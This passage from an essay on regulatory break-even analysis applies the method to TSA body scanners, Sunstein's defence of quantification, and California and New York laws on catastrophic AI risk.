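TSA entered the monetary value of the scanners' benefits as "N/A" in its summary tables. It said the scanners would have to prevent an attack every five years or every 23 years to cover their cost, but it never claimed that they would.

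The threshold depends on many choices. In the 2013 proposal, the scanners cost $295.56 million a year, so they would have had to save one A380 about every 16 years to break even. That estimate later fell, mainly because TSA recalculated how many hours its staff spent operating the scanners. Also, about two-thirds of the ten-year cost was incurred before 2015, and a decision made in 2016 couldn't recover that money. Using only the costs for 2015 to 2017, about $236 million a year, the A380 threshold is one attack every 20 years.

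TSA left out indirect losses, such as the economic damage if people become afraid to fly, and said it had therefore underestimated the benefits. If those losses were as large as the direct ones, the scanners would need to prevent only half as many attacks to justify their cost. In comments for the Cato Institute, Jim Harper, John Mueller and Mark Stewart pointed to omissions that favoured the scanners, including deaths on the road when travellers drive to avoid them. They concluded that the scanners were not cost-effective and that the risk of terrorists killing an airline passenger was already acceptably low.

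The threshold also counts only attacks that the scanners prevent. If scanners stopped or deterred half of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, the A380 figures would justify them only if there were at least one such bomber about every 12 years. TSA listed four plots between 2001 and 2012 that involved non-metallic explosives. All four failed for reasons other than scanners, and in one of them the bombs were hidden in printer cartridges sent as air freight, which passenger scanners don't check. The list shows that the threat was real, but not how often scanners would prevent an attack that would otherwise succeed.

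The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on major rules, repeated the break-even range in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) and found that TSA had followed the required procedure. It didn't say whether the scanners were likely to meet the threshold.

TSA also used break-even analysis for a proposed rule on aircraft security. According to a Mercatus Center review, TSA lacked the data to calculate the risk of an attack, or what people would pay to reduce it, so it calculated break-even figures for four attack scenarios. The review gave the analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty, but none for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked. RAND combined break-even analysis with a probabilistic model of terrorism to assess a rule on travel documents at land borders. An assessor can use such a model to estimate the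 existing risk and then calculate what share of it the rule must remove to break even, but anyone who disputes the estimate will also dispute the share.

### Sunstein's defence of break-even analysis

From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) argues that agencies should quantify what they can, admit what they can't, and use break-even analysis for the rest, which means stating how much the unquantified benefits would have to be worth to justify the rule's cost. He opens with a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Transportation Department expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million, and perhaps as much as $924 million, but could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits in its main estimates. On most reasonable assumptions, the cost exceeded those benefits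 by at least $200 million. The department adopted the rule anyway, partly because drivers without cameras sometimes kill their own young children, and the standard value of a life may not capture what those parents suffer.

Sunstein offers three ways to keep agencies from using the method to justify whatever they wanted to do. Sometimes an agency can find a lower or upper bound for the uncertain benefit, and the rule passes if the lower bound is above the threshold. Sometimes it can compare the benefit with something that already has an accepted value, such as a reduced risk of death. If neither works, it should say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs, which he calls conditional justification. In rare cases, regulators may simply have to pick.

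The first approach works for the reporting rule, where it amounts to applying the belief-neutral criterion. It doesn't work for the testing rule, because that rule's break-even probability lies between the two parties' estimates. The second approach can help to value the deaths and damage, but not to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. The tests can therefore be justified only conditionally, as worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The developer and the regulator could both accept that statement and still disagree about whether the tests are worthwhile.

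The main objection to break-even analysis is that it turns a dispute about a rule's value into a dispute about whether the risk exceeds the threshold, and people may disagree about that just as much. The Cato Institute's commenters, for example, could oppose the scanners without rejecting TSA's method.

Sunstein can fairly reply that the second dispute is easier to have. Comparing a risk with 1% may show people that one they called "very low" is above that figure, or that one they called "serious" is not. The method seems most useful when the threshold is very high or very low, and least useful when reasonable estimates lie on both sides of it.

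Agencies may also use break-even analysis to avoid harder work. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the push for such analysis unless it draws attention and resources away from measuring benefits. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) suggests that combining measured and unmeasured effects may basically be a value judgement for the president and his appointees, and presents break-even analysis as one way for analysts to help. This view is plausible when the missing figure is the value of dignity or privacy, but less satisfactory when it is a probability, because an election doesn't make an official's estimate of a risk more accurate.

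### California's vetoed bill

Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, not to Congress or state legislatures, and states have passed the main American laws on catastrophic risks from AI. California requires its agencies to assess the economic effects of major regulations, but its legislature can pass a bill without such an assessment. The legislature's appropriations committees estimate what a bill will cost the state budget. A welfare assessment would also need the costs to developers, the value of any products the law delays, and the harm the law is likely to prevent.

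SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill set no probability at which a risk became "unreasonable", but it defined critical harm to include mass casualties and certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million.

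The bill's supporters and opponents mostly argued without probabilities too. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but gave no figure for it. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Its warning that AI might enable serious misuse within one to three years gave a time frame but no probability. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate such risks instead.

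Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He feared the bill would give the public a false sense of security. These objections mainly concern how well the bill would work, not how likely a catastrophe is. A person could accept the regulator's 5% estimate and still reject a $10 billion rule that removed less than a fifth of the risk.

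An assessor could test SB 1047 against the belief-neutral criterion by calculating its net benefit under each side's beliefs. That would require each side's estimate of the probability of critical harm, an estimate of how much of that risk the bill would have removed, and the full cost of compliance and delay. Applying minimax regret would require the same figures. Without them, an assessor has no basis for saying whether Newsom's veto made society better or worse off.

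### Laws that require disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. In its June 2025 report, the group argued that inaction could be extremely harmful if those who foresee the most extreme risks are right, which it considered uncertain. This argument resembles Sunstein's conditional justification but has no threshold.

SB 53, which California Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material."

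SB 53 is closer to the reporting rule than to the testing rule, so it might pass under a wide range of beliefs. Whether it does depends largely on how much disclosure reduces the risk. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that compliance costs developers a combined $50 million a year. It shows how often an incident would have to happen without the law for the law's benefits to cover that cost.

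| Share of incidents the law prevents | If each incident costs $1bn | If each incident costs $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Five times a year | Once every 200 years |
| 10% | Once every 2 years | Once every 2,000 years |
| 50% | Once every 10 years | Once every 10,000 years |

SB 53 covers incidents of both sizes, so an assessor would have to estimate the probability of each. A developer who thought that published plans changed nobody's behaviour could reject the law however likely they considered a catastrophe, while another might accept it despite thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Anthropic endorsed the law before Newsom signed it, but one developer's support doesn't satisfy the no-betting or unanimity tests, which require every affected party to agree.

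New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It also creates an office to oversee those developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and presented it as building on California's framework. Amendments brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the companies the New York law covers already have to comply with California's SB 53, so an assessor should ask what the New York law adds, as we did when considering the testing rule on top of the reporting rule. If California's law has already removed most of the risk that disclosure can remove, a second law with the same requirements may achieve little, though it may also cost little. One difference is that New York generally gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days,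 or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. To value the faster reports, an assessor would need to know how often a danger that didn't seem urgent at first could become a catastrophe in the 12 days between the two general deadlines, and what officials could do to stop it.
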